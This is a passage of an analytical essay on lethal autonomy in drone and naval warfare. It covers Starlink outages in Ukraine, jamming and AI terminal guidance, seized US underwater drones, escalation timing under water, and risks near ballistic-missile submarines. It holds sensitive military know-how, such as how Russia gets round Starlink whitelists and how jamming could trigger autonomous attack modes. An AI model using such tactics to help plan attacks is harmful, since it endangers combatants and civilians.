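A different version appeared a year later, in September 2023, when American news outlets published an excerpt from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly ordered his engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea to disrupt the attack (Snopes (2023)). Musk replied that he had only refused an emergency request to switch coverage on, which would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune (2023)). Isaacson then retracted his account, writing that the Ukrainians had mistakenly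 thought coverage reached Crimea (TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*).

The corrected accounts still differ. Musk said the area had never been activated. According to the Washington Post's correction, quoted in The Daily Wire's *Author corrects reporting on Elon Musk cutting Ukraine's access to Starlink*, he had already disabled coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast before the attack began. An existing boundary could explain the abrupt loss that the participants remember, because a boat crossing one loses its link as suddenly as it would if someone switched off the service. But the distances don't fit well, since Sevastopol is on the coast and boats 70 kilometres away should have lost contact at least 30 kilometres earlier. An existing boundary is still the more likely explanation, because Isaacson withdrew the main claim against it.

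Either way, the planners had unknowingly sent the boats where Starlink would not work. According to Isaacson's excerpt, the boats washed ashore harmlessly. Isaacson calls them submarine drones, but they must have kept an antenna above the water to use Starlink.

The Ukrainians asked Musk for Starlink coverage, and when he refused, they modified the drone boats. On 29 October, six weeks after the failed attack, they struck Sevastopol with both boats and aerial drones. Video from the boats shows that people could see through the onboard cameras again.

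### Russia's smuggled terminals

Starlink has never officially been sold in Russia. Russians imported terminals through other countries and registered them to front men, and by the end of 2025 the Russian army was mounting antennas on drones that could strike 80 kilometres behind the front line, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that a Russian special unit used live video from such drones to attack moving traffic on the Pokrovsk–Dnipro highway, a main Ukrainian supply route.

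Ukraine and SpaceX were slow to respond to Russia's use of Starlink, probably because Ukrainian troops had many more unverified terminals than the Russians did (Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026)). In early February 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX introduced a whitelist that allowed only verified terminals to work in Ukraine. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said that Russian assaults then declined along parts of the front (bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026)).

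Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russia had working naval drones by the summer of 2025 and planned to use them on a large scale in 2026, but that the Starlink block stopped the campaign before it began. Russian engineers tried other communication systems, which either failed or were too unstable to use (Euromaidan Press' *Russia planned major naval counteroffensive against Ukraine in 2026*).

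Beskrestnov works for one side in the war, and the evidence for the size of the planned campaign is his own statement. On 23 June 2026 he reported that Ukrainian forces had destroyed several Russian boats heading for Ukraine's south-western coast, all fitted with Starlink terminals (Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine eliminates Russian unmanned boats powered by Starlink, official says*). The Ukrainian navy counted three, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s sea drones run on smuggled Starlink*.

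These boats support his claim that Russia had no good substitute, since a navy with one would hardly rely on a service that SpaceX can switch off. But they also show that the block did not end the campaign. StrategyPage's *Russia* (2026) reports that by October Russia was rapidly expanding its naval drone programmes and delivering new surface and underwater types. The block probably delayed Russia's campaign and made it smaller.

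The Maritime Executive's *Russia is Fitting its Drone Boats With Illicit Starlink Terminals* (2026) reports that Russian units try to pay Ukrainian civilians to register terminals for them, as one way around the whitelist. It also reports that Russia and Ukraine are both experimenting with fibre-optic control for long-range surface drones.

Both navies therefore responded to a lost link mainly by looking for another one. One likely reason is cost. A Ukrainian drone boat costs roughly $250,000 and a Starlink terminal a few hundred dollars, so even a smuggled terminal costs far less than a boat wasted on the wrong ship. Buying a terminal is also much faster than developing software that could reliably pick out a warship in a crowded harbour.

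### Ukraine's own link slows down

In October 2026 Ukraine had trouble with Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which SpaceX provides under American government contracts. From 14 October drones began to lose their connection above speeds that ranged from 72 to 161 kilometres per hour in different units, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Kuragina's *Tethered to Starlink* (2026) reports that recorded hits on Russian equipment were 71 per cent below the previous month's average on the first day, though one day is a small sample.

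Kuragina writes that the limits ended on 24 October and that President Zelenskyy announced their return on 12 November. SpaceX told Altman that this was false and nothing had changed (*Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, 2026). *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that two Ukrainian soldiers said the limits were still in place in mid-November. It is also unclear who ordered the October limits. Militarnyi attributes them to a White House request, and Musk said such decisions belonged to the American government, but Altman cites a Wall Street Journal report that Musk gave the order himself.

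A speed limit affects boats less than aircraft. The November limit of 161 kilometres per hour is 87 knots, far faster than a drone boat can go. The lowest October limit, 72 kilometres per hour, is 39 knots, so many boats would have had to slow down only slightly to stay connected to their remote pilots.

Ukrainian units coped by testing which speeds kept their drones connected and flying them more slowly, which made them easier to shoot down. In the longer term, Kuragina thinks the most realistic alternative to Starshield is a mix of communication channels and more autonomous drones, because an independent satellite network would take years to build.

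### A few seconds without a pilot

Small aerial drones lose contact much more often, because jammers have become common in trenches and on vehicles. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official said in 2024 that the hit rate of most units flying small video-guided drones had fallen to 30 to 50 per cent, and to as little as 10 per cent for new pilots.

One remedy is to fly a second drone higher up as a relay, so that the pilot's signal has a clearer path. Another is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which it unreels behind it as a Mk 48 torpedo unreels its wire. Jammers have no effect on light inside the cable, but the cable adds weight, can snag or break, and usually limits the drone's range to a few tens of kilometres.

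In the third remedy, terminal guidance, the pilot flies by video until the target comes into view and then marks it on the screen. Software locks on to that part of the image and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming then cuts the pilot off. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes a module called TFL-1 that guides a drone for the last 400 to 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds.

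The range at which Ukrainian software can recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and two in good conditions, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Two kilometres is still only 72 seconds of flight. The autonomous stretch is short because software can't home on a target too small for the camera to make out, and because many jammers protect only the area around them, so the pilot loses contact near the end of the flight. Even if the link failed at launch, a small drone's battery would run out in well under an hour.

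The pilot usually still has a picture when the target comes into view, so little is lost by letting a person choose the target. Janes reports that the operator typically selects the target before the drone attacks by itself. According to Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, Ukrainian pilots still flew drones manually until the last stretch in June 2026, and the military probably did not want full autonomy even if engineers could build it. Ukraine says that a human must make any decision to strike (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*).

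In 2024 and early 2025 the Russian and Ukrainian armies had trouble with machine-learning drones and turned instead to drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The paper describes footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

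Since then some aerial weapons have gone beyond terminal guidance. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen its own target with an AI system. Investigators found an Nvidia computer on board with unencrypted object-recognition software, which they could read, according to Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. Readable code is much better evidence than a manufacturer's brochure, but the finding comes from Ukrainian investigators, and software that can choose a target does not by itself prove that no pilot chose one.

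Ukraine has drones that can do something similar. LB.ua reports that the Bumblebee, made by a company owned by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, can work with or without a pilot. In September 2026, a Swedish drone in a NATO-backed test picked its own target and struck it inside an area people had drawn on a map (Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). This is the rung on the ladder of delegation where a machine chooses a target within a set class and area.

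### How the causes of silence compare

| | Jamming of small aerial drones | Loss of a satellite service | Seawater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of silence | Usually seconds or minutes | Minutes, or the rest of the mission | Hours, days or weeks |
| Cause | An enemy | A supplier or a government | Physics |
| Substitutes for the link | Cable, relay drone, other frequencies | Other terminals or networks, relay aircraft | Mast, buoy or short acoustic link, all of which may expose the vehicle |
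| Background | Detailed pictures, but many vehicles, people and decoys | The same on land; other ships at sea | Mostly sound, with heavy traffic in a strait |
| Combat data for training | Abundant | Plentiful on land, scarcer at sea | Almost none |
| Speed of redesign | Days to months | Six weeks in 2022 | Often years |

An enemy who cuts a drone's link can choose when and where it loses contact. If an army programs its drones to search for targets by themselves when they lose contact, its enemy could trigger the search by jamming them near a row of decoys or the army's own vehicles. Delegation is safer under water in this respect, because the sea rather than an enemy breaks the link. Before an uncrewed submarine leaves, a planner knows roughly where it will lose contact and can rehearse what happens next.

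A jammed drone may regain contact with its pilot if it flies out of the jammer's range, or if soldiers destroy the jammer. But a submerged vehicle usually has to risk rising to restore contact.

The kind of evidence the sensors provide matters more than how cluttered the background is. A road near the front is much more cluttered than the open ocean, and a mistake there can easily kill civilians, as at the petrol station. But a camera a few hundred metres away shows the shape of a vehicle, while an uncrewed submarine in a strait may have only a faint engine noise among hundreds of others.

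The largest gap is in data. Ukraine has retrained publicly available AI models on its own recordings from the front, according to Breaking Defense (2025). CSIS says such models need a constant supply of new data because enemies keep changing their camouflage. Each country makes millions of small drones a year. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent takes 300 faultless trials. An army using a million drones a year, or about 2,700 a day, could collect that many attacks in under three hours, though many would fail for other reasons.

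A navy with 24 uncrewed submarines running back-to-back 28-day patrols would complete about 310 patrols a year. If every patrol included one attack, the navy would need nearly a year of war to learn what the army could learn in a morning. In peacetime it would have to rely on exercises.

### Which route leads further

There is a strong case that jamming is the faster route to lethal autonomy, because the hardware is cheap, the need is immediate, and the number of weapons is enormous. Ukraine had already put AI guidance into thousands of drones when *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* appeared. CSIS says autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times as likely to succeed. A unit without it therefore needs three to four times as many drones for the same result, which few commanders would accept in a long war.

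Terminal guidance could be extended from the last 500 metres to a whole district, perhaps with only new software, because the same camera and computer can search for a target as well as follow one. The drone that hit the petrol station carried a computer that anyone can buy. CAPTOR had similar authority decades earlier, but it was never used in combat.

However, most of these drones have authority over only a small task. If a pilot marks a tank and the drone flies the last 18 seconds alone, a person has chosen the target on evidence less than a minute old. The uncrewed submarine spends ten days in the strait, which is 48,000 times as long. During that time it has to avoid nets, estimate its position, classify passing ships and act under orders that a ceasefire may have made obsolete. Even an aerial drone that chooses its own target rarely flies long enough for the political situation to change.

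Losing a satellite service could make the two routes to autonomy more alike. Cook reports that Ukrainian drones use Starshield to strike up to 125 miles (200 kilometres) behind the front, a flight of about 75 minutes at 160 kilometres per hour. If the link failed soon after launch, the drone could still reach a bridge or a depot, because Ukraine's long-range drones can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, then switch to autonomous control for the final approach (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). But nobody could have picked out a moving supply truck in advance, so the drone would have to search a road and choose among the vehicles on it, or return without striking.

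Losing the satellites therefore encourages wider delegation of authority to the drone than local jamming does, though for an hour rather than a week. But in 2022 and 2026, naval drone operators first tried to restore the connection. They could do so because a boat is already on the surface, where it can switch to another terminal or network. An uncrewed submarine that has to stay hidden has almost no such alternatives.

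### When the controlling ship is lost

A naval drone can also lose contact because its operators are dead. In October 2026 the US Navy's acting secretary, Hung Cao, announced that the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts had deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel. "Imagine having more guns out there," he said, according to Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*. The navy has not identified the vessel or its payload, but reports suggest the vessel is a Seahawk, built by the American company Leidos (Kantor, 2026, in *US Navy Deploys First Strike Group Equipped With A 'Large-Size' Drone Ship*).

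If an enemy sinks a destroyer that controls several armed vessels, the vessels lose contact with it just when the rest of the group most needs their missiles. Like a submerged vehicle, they have no way to determine why the messages have stopped. An enemy with a jammer could therefore trigger an attack if the vessels were programmed to attack on losing contact, or keep them from fighting if they were programmed to stop.

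Navies have long used seniority to decide who takes command when an admiral dies, and every captain knows who is next. A navy could give its uncrewed vessels a similar order of succession. After ten minutes without a valid message from the destroyer, a vessel would accept orders from a named cruiser, then from the carrier, then from a headquarters ashore by satellite. If it heard from none of them, it would hold its fire and sail to a meeting point. At 25 knots, it would travel about 4 nautical miles during the ten-minute wait.

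The difficult part is making sure that exactly one ship is in command. If jamming separates the group, the destroyer may still be afloat and controlling two of its vessels while the cruiser takes over the other two. The two ships could then send their vessels after the same target or into each other's path. Each new controller also needs the right codes, and every additional ship that holds them gives an enemy another chance to capture or copy them. The handover would also add to the workload of the cruiser's crew, who would have to take over several extra vessels in the middle of a battle without knowing what the destroyer's officers had seen or intended.

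A list of successors works only while somebody on it can reach the vessel. Shephard reports that Admiral Caudle of the US Navy warned a conference in Venice against assuming that Ukraine's success with drones on land would carry over to 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific. A vessel travelling at 15 knots would take about two weeks to cover that distance. If an enemy disabled or jammed the satellites, and the vessel was too far from other ships for ordinary radio, it could be out of contact for days even on the surface. The officers sending it would therefore have to decide before it left what it may attack, as they would for an uncrewed submarine. But because the vessel would already be on the surface, the navy could try to restore contact by long-range radio or by sending an aircraft, without making it give up a hiding place.

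## Seized underwater drones and the slow pace of confrontation under water

When an uncrewed vessel stops responding, its owner can't immediately tell whether it has broken down or an enemy has taken it. China took an American underwater drone in 2016, and Iran says it took two in September 2026. None of these incidents is known to have set off a rapid exchange of attacks. That fits the hopeful argument that events in underwater war move slowly enough for people to intervene.

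### Five days in December 2016

On 15 December 2016 the USNS Bowditch, a US Navy survey ship with a civilian crew, was collecting two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. The gliders measured temperature, salinity and other properties of seawater that affect sonar. The crew had already recovered one when a Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and took the other, according to a Reuters report carried by MarineLink. The seized glider had just finished a programmed route and was returning to the ship, according to *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016).

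The incident took place within about 500 yards. The Americans radioed to demand the glider back, and the Chinese crew acknowledged the call but ignored the demand. *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (Cronk, 2016) reports that the crew said only, "We are returning to normal operations," as they sailed away.

On Friday the Pentagon disclosed the seizure, and American officials said they had lodged a formal protest. The glider cost about $150,000 and used commercially available technology. Even so, Mira Rapp-Hooper of the Center for a New American Security called the seizure "highly escalatory".

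On Saturday China's foreign ministry said that China and the United States were handling the matter through military channels (RSIS, *China says ‘appropriately’ handling seizure of US navy drone*, 2016). The same day, the Pentagon announced that China had agreed to return the glider (Perlez and Rosenberg, *China Agrees to Return Seized Drone, Ending Standoff, Pentagon Says*, 2016). Donald Trump, then president-elect, accused China on Twitter of stealing it. About 11 hours later he wrote that the United States should let China keep it.

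On Sunday China's defence ministry said the Chinese crew had found an unidentified device and examined it to protect passing ships. The Diplomat's *China Says Will Hand Over Captured US Drone* (2016) points out that this seems to contradict the American account, in which the Bowditch's crew repeatedly told the Chinese whose device it was. The ministry also complained that the United States had publicised the incident.

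On Monday a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the glider had been spying. Its spokeswoman replied that the reporter should ask the American military, according to *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone* (2017).

The Chinese ship handed the glider to the destroyer USS Mustin at midday on Tuesday 20 December, near the site of the seizure. It was still Monday night in Washington, so the Pentagon dates the return to 19 December.

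Fravel, a specialist on China's territorial disputes, notes in *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone* (2016) that the seizure took place outside even the broad area China claims in the South China Sea. He therefore considers it a political act, and thinks the drone's quick, calm return suggests that China's top leaders may not have approved the seizure. If so, the five days before the return gave Beijing time to correct a decision made lower down, which is the best evidence in this case that time restrains escalation.

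The Chinese boat took the glider within minutes. Diplomats then had five days because the glider was unarmed, nobody was hurt, and neither country lost much by waiting, not because the glider was slow. When an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the Chinese pilot died and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days. A glider has no crew to hold, so it is easier to seize and to give back.

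The Americans also saw the whole seizure. These gliders can stay at sea for up to five months (Blanchard, 2016, *China returns underwater drone, U.S. condemns 'unlawful' seizure*). If the Chinese had taken a glider hundreds of miles from its ship, the US Navy might have known only that the glider had missed its next report.

### Two claims in the Strait of Hormuz

On 8 September 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran made its first claim to have seized a US underwater drone. The Revolutionary Guards made the claim without evidence but promised footage, according to *Iran claims it seized US underwater drone near Hormuz, provides no evidence* (Ben Ari, 2026). Iranian television then showed close-ups of the hull and sensors. The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* identified the drone from these images as probably a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre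 vehicle that Anduril builds for survey work and other missions.

The American military said that one of its underwater drones had "malfunctioned more than a day ago" while surveying regional waters. It called the drone an older model that had collected no sensitive data. Ali and Brock (2026) note in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* that the Pentagon did not address Iran's claim of capture.

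The United States admitted losing the use of a drone, and the footage makes it very likely that Iran obtained it. It is less clear how. The Revolutionary Guards said they had "trapped" it, but they could also have picked it up after it failed, since a one-knot current carries a drifting drone 24 nautical miles in a day.

Iran's second claim, on 27 September, is much weaker. The Revolutionary Guards said they had captured a REMUS 600, a smaller survey drone, in an intelligence and electronic warfare operation, according to Press TV's *IRGC captures second US underwater drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Their spokesman called it a Mk 18 Mod 2 Kingfish, the US Navy's version of the REMUS 600.

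This time the United States denied the claim. Captain Tim Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, said, "We have positive control of all of our operational drone assets" (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Iran’s Revolutionary Guard captured American underwater drone*, 2026). A drone that has broken down is arguably no longer "operational", so the denial could be literally true even if Iran had one. But Iran's word isn't strong evidence either. *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV* (Barrett, 2026) reports that earlier in September an American official had denied that an Iranian video showed an American surface drone on fire. In November O'Connor still described both captures as Iranian claims.

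Iran showed no sign of returning the Dive-LD. On 22 September it said it would begin reverse-engineering the drone (Press TV's *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026)). In 2022, when the two countries were not at war, Iranian ships twice seized American surface drones. They released one after US Navy forces put pressure on them, and returned two others the day after seizing them.

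No published account links a later American attack to either drone. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the United States was already striking Iran and retaliation for a drone would be hard to distinguish from its other attacks. *US Responds To Iran's Claim Of Seizing Underwater Drone* (Shrivastav, 2026) reports that the United States had just destroyed five Iranian tankers.

Capturing an armed vehicle would be more dangerous. If officers had given it permission in advance to attack certain ships, that permission would be stored on board. If the capturing country's engineers broke the encryption, they could learn which of their own country's ships the vehicle was authorized to sink, and under what conditions. In peacetime, that discovery could cause a worse crisis than the seizure.

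### Why slowness might restrain a conflict

How far flash escalation goes before people can stop it depends on how long each round of action and response takes.

Suppose a government needs six hours to learn of an attack, decide what to do and get orders to its forces. If each round of a confrontation takes 33 hours, the government can intervene well before the second. At six minutes a round, there would be time for 60 rounds before its orders arrived, so the vehicles would run out of torpedoes long before then.

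| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| A 50-knot torpedo covers 5 nautical miles | 6 minutes |
| A vehicle at 3 knots covers 5 nautical miles | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| A vehicle at 3 knots covers 100 nautical miles | 33 hours |
| The owner of a vehicle that reports every three days notices its silence | Up to 3 days |
| China returned the American glider | 5 days |
| Britain and its allies tracked three Russian submarines | More than a month |

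Uncertainty about contacts can slow a confrontation further. An officer who hears a faint engine noise may need hours to decide what it is, and has a good reason not to shoot before then. Vehicles also have trouble hearing each other, so one side's machines are less likely to react to the other's than trading programs are to react to each other when they all watch the same prices.

Britain's account of a Russian operation in early 2026 shows how slow an underwater confrontation can be. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Secretary No9 speech* (2026), John Healey said that British and allied forces had tracked an Akula-class attack submarine and two specialised submarines north of the UK. The specialised submarines belonged to GUGI, Russia's deep-sea research directorate, and Healey said they are designed to survey underwater infrastructure such as cables and pipelines in peacetime and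 sabotage it in a conflict.

The operation lasted more than a month. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK exposes covert Russian submarine operation in and around UK waters*, British forces concluded that the attack submarine was a distraction from the other two, and Britain and its allies then deliberately let the Russians know they were being watched. Britain says the submarines went home. A week after Healey's speech, Britain described the episode to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe "in the spirit of transparency and risk reduction" (UK, Norway and the Netherlands' *Joint Statement on Russian submarine activity in the Atlantic* (2026)).

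The British government had an interest in presenting this as a success. Thomas (2026), in *UK admits Russian submarines operated over subsea cables for a month*, calls it an admission that Britain could not keep the submarines away. He writes that nobody has said publicly what the submarines did near the cables, though Healey said there was no evidence of damage. In both accounts, commanders had weeks to study the submarines, consult Norway and choose a warning rather than force.

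That warning worked on crewed submarines. Thomas writes that aircraft dropped sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines, to show the Russians that they had been detected. A captain can take the hint and leave. With an uncrewed submarine, engineers would have to decide beforehand what such a signal means:

- If the vehicle always leaves when it detects sonobuoys, an enemy can drive it off with a few cheap devices.
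- If it ignores them, the other side may try something more forceful.
- If it treats them as the start of an attack, it could repeat the mistake the crew of B-59 nearly made in 1962.

Watching a slow contact closely also takes many people and flying hours. Britain used 500 people to respond to three submarines, and its aircraft flew more than 450 hours. Even if no flights overlapped, that covers only about 60 per cent of a month, so the round-the-clock watch also depended on ships and allies. At the same rate, watching 20 vehicles would take more than 3,000 people. A navy facing that many would have to leave some unwatched, even if they moved slowly.

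### The last six minutes

A vehicle's slow approach gives the other side time only if somebody notices it. If an uncrewed submarine travels at 3 knots and a ship first hears it at 5 nautical miles, the ship's captain cannot use the 33 hours it spent covering the previous 100. The submarine would take another 1 hour and 40 minutes to reach the ship, but its torpedo would take six minutes.

A target moving at 5 knots travels half a nautical mile in those six minutes, so it has little chance of outrunning the torpedo. It can release decoys, or it can fire back in the direction the torpedo came from, which submarine crews train to do. The crew may not know who attacked them, or even whether the noise they hear is a torpedo or a decoy. Sonar operators on USS Blandy confused the two in 1962.

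If both sides left that response to software, an encounter could be over before anyone ashore had read the first report. In the strait example, the staff took 20 minutes to answer a request, more than three times as long as the torpedo's run. The slow pace of confrontation under water therefore doesn't rule out flash escalation between two vehicles that are close together.

Poor communication under water stops people from correcting vehicles, but it also makes a fight between vehicles less likely to spread. A vehicle 100 nautical miles away will probably have no information about the fight, so it has nothing to react to.

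A navy could remove this protection by accident. Suppose software at headquarters responded to a report of an attack by broadcasting wider permission to fire. A very low frequency station could send the order in about a second, and every vehicle shallow enough to receive it would become more dangerous at almost the same time. Having an officer approve any broadcast that widens permissions would add little to the response time, since the vehicles may need hours to reach a target anyway.

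### When the news comes late

Owners can take days to learn that they have lost a vessel under water. The American submarine USS Scorpion sank in the Atlantic on 22 May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The navy raised the alarm only on 27 May, when the submarine failed to arrive at its base in Virginia. Searchers found the wreck about five months later, and experts still disagree about why it sank. Some writers have blamed the Soviet Union, without good evidence.

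Suppose an uncrewed submarine reports every three days and then misses a report. At 3 knots it could be up to 216 nautical miles from its last known position, somewhere in an area about the size of Spain. Searchers can concentrate on a narrow strip if it was following a programmed route. Mission-level autonomy makes a loss harder to explain, because searchers have much less information about where to look when the submarine was free to choose its own track.

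How a government interprets the silence will depend heavily on what it already suspects. If mission-ending faults occur once every 60 days on average, the chance of a fault in any three days is about 5 per cent. If the government puts the chance of an enemy attack in those days at 1 per cent, it should conclude that a fault is about five times as likely as an attack. During a crisis it might put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, and an attack would then be about twice as likely as a fault.

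A state that loses an underwater drone could blame the wrong country. Several navies may use the same strait, and a fishing net or a merchant ship's propeller can destroy a drone without anyone reporting it. Another state might falsely claim a capture for prestige, or keep quiet about a real one. The consequences of a mistake could be far worse if the missing drone had been near another state's ballistic-missile submarines.

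Waiting for evidence can help. The South Korean warship Cheonan sank on 26 March 2010, killing 46 sailors. Investigators concluded after about eight weeks that a North Korean torpedo had sunk it, which North Korea denies. South Korea waited for their report before responding, mainly by cutting trade. But the Cheonan sank in shallow water, some of its crew survived, and the investigators recovered parts of a torpedo. An uncrewed submarine lost in the deep ocean might leave no witnesses and no reachable wreckage.

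Late news also means that mistakes take longer to correct. If the vehicle in the strait sank a landing ship the day after the ceasefire, its owner might first hear of the attack from the other government. Officials could truthfully reply that they had ordered the ceasefire and knew of no attack, then have to withdraw that answer a day later. By then the other government might have taken it for a lie and retaliated.

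Submerged vehicles can't acknowledge an order to stop, and weapons on the seabed can be even harder to recall. The other government would therefore have to decide whether to hold back without proof that no further attack was coming.

### Too fast to stop, or too poorly observed

People may be unable to stop escalation because it happens too fast for them to act, even when they can see it, or because it is too poorly observed for them to know what happened, who did it or whether it is still going on, even when they have time to act. Both problems can occur in the same incident. For example, a six-minute exchange of torpedoes could leave two governments arguing for a week about who fired first.

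The known cases better support the worry about poor observation. In 2016 American sailors watched the seizure from 500 yards away, and Britain and Norway followed the Russian submarines for weeks. Both times, people saw enough to respond with words and warnings. In the Strait of Hormuz, outsiders still can't tell how Iran got the first drone, or whether it ever had the second. That confusion caused no known escalation, but the two countries were already at war over much larger matters.

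There is no public case of automated weapons escalating an underwater fight faster than people could intervene. This is weak reassurance, because armed uncrewed submarines from two navies are not publicly known to have ever met. The public record is also selective. China would have preferred to keep the 2016 seizure quiet, and Britain disclosed the Russian operation only when it suited ministers.

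The two dangers need different precautions. A rule that a vehicle must wait ten minutes before firing gives people a chance to intervene only if they can contact the vehicle. Reporting is more useful against poor observation, and it reveals little more about the vehicle's position after an attack, because the noise of firing a torpedo has already given away roughly where it is. The vehicle could therefore release a buoy as it fires, to tell its owner what it attacked and on what evidence. Engineers could also fit a buoy that floats free when the vehicle fails, so that a breakdown is less likely to look like an attack.

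## Uncrewed vehicles near ballistic-missile submarines

A lost drone or a mistaken torpedo attack would matter most near ballistic-missile submarines. An enemy might hope to destroy a state's missile silos and bomber bases within half an hour, since it knows where they are. But it would still have to expect nuclear retaliation from the submarines, because it doesn't know their locations. This second-strike ability also lets a government wait during a crisis, but waiting looks more dangerous if the government begins to doubt that its submarines will survive.

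American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific to hide in and need no escorts. Russian and Chinese missile submarines are easier to detect and leave from ports close to American allies (Stefanick, 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*). They therefore tend to stay near home in protected waters called bastions, such as the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk for Russia and the South China Sea for China. Aircraft, warships and attack submarines guard these waters, so a conventional naval battle there would take place near submarines carrying nuclear weapons.

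### Posen's argument and the replies

The American political scientist Barry Posen described the danger in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), about a possible war on NATO's northern flank. To protect its Atlantic convoys, NATO would want to sink Soviet attack submarines near their Arctic bases. Soviet missile submarines sheltered in the same waters, and NATO crews could not always tell the two apart. Even if NATO never fired at the missile submarines, sinking their escorts and bombing their bases would leave them exposed.

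Soviet leaders would see their second-strike force shrinking without knowing why. They might conclude that NATO was preparing to disarm them, and respond by loosening control of their nuclear weapons, using a few against the ships hunting their submarines, or launching missiles before they lost them. This could happen without anyone wanting a nuclear war or any equipment failing. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), Posen calls such escalation a "natural accompaniment" of conventional fighting.

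The US Navy disagreed. Its Maritime Strategy of 1986 openly called for attacking Soviet missile submarines in their bastions during a conventional war. Admiral James Watkins, then head of the navy, argued that fighting at sea was unlikely to cause nuclear escalation, because the Soviet Union cared most about the land war and would gain nothing by escalating with fewer missiles left. His argument is a reasonable answer to the fear of an all-out launch, but a weaker one to the fear of limited nuclear use at sea, which the captain of B-59 had considered in 1962 with far less provocation.

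Past experience is also somewhat reassuring. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled that the navy could "do a body count" of Soviet missile submarines and had an attack submarine following those at sea. The trailing didn't cause a nuclear crisis, but it was covert and took place in peacetime, when nobody was sinking the escorts.

*Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books on nuclear strategy, gives a further reply, arguing that fear of inadvertent escalation can deter war between nuclear powers. But if leaders start a conventional war anyway, that deterrent has already failed.

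These replies make nuclear use seem less likely, but they don't remove the mechanism Posen described. *Pathways to Disaster* (2023), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, applies a similar argument to Russia and NATO today and adds that Russia's command and warning systems are deteriorating. Uncrewed vehicles could make the problem worse by reducing what a navy risks when it enters a bastion. By Stefanick's figures, the United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022, so it now has good reason not to risk them there. A navy with dozens of expendable vehicles would have less reason to stay out.

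### What Sea Hunter was built to follow

The best-known uncrewed submarine hunter, Sea Hunter, is a surface vessel. It came from a project DARPA began in 2010, called the Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV). The vessel was meant to find a submarine and follow it for as long as necessary, at a fraction of a submarine's cost.

According to DARPA's *ACTUV* page, the targets were quiet diesel-electric submarines, and the vessel would operate for months under "sparse" remote supervision. Unlike a submerged tracker, Sea Hunter can use a satellite link while it follows a submarine. But it is visible, so an enemy could block or seize it.

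DARPA did not present the project as a way to hunt nuclear-powered missile submarines, which can travel fast underwater for weeks. That distinction protects large nuclear powers better than small ones, because North Korea's missile submarines are diesel-electric and Israel is widely believed to keep nuclear-armed cruise missiles on diesel-electric boats.

The published tests mostly concerned seamanship. Before Sea Hunter was ready, engineers tried its software on smaller boats in 101 scenarios, and the software kept the boats a safe distance of 1 kilometre from another surface vessel, according to Naval Technology. Sea Hunter passed three tests of the international collision rules in 2017. DARPA's *ACTUV “Sea Hunter” Prototype Transitions to Office of Naval Research* (2018) reports that it also took part in trials with a towed airborne sensor mast and with mine-clearing equipment.

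DARPA's account of these trials does not mention any test in which Sea Hunter tracked a submarine. David Stupples, an engineer at City St George's, University of London, writes that Sea Hunter has tracked a diesel-electric submarine for long periods without human intervention, but he gives no date or details. The navy could have run such a test in secret. The public evidence shows that Sea Hunter can avoid ships, which is much easier than following a submarine that is trying to escape.

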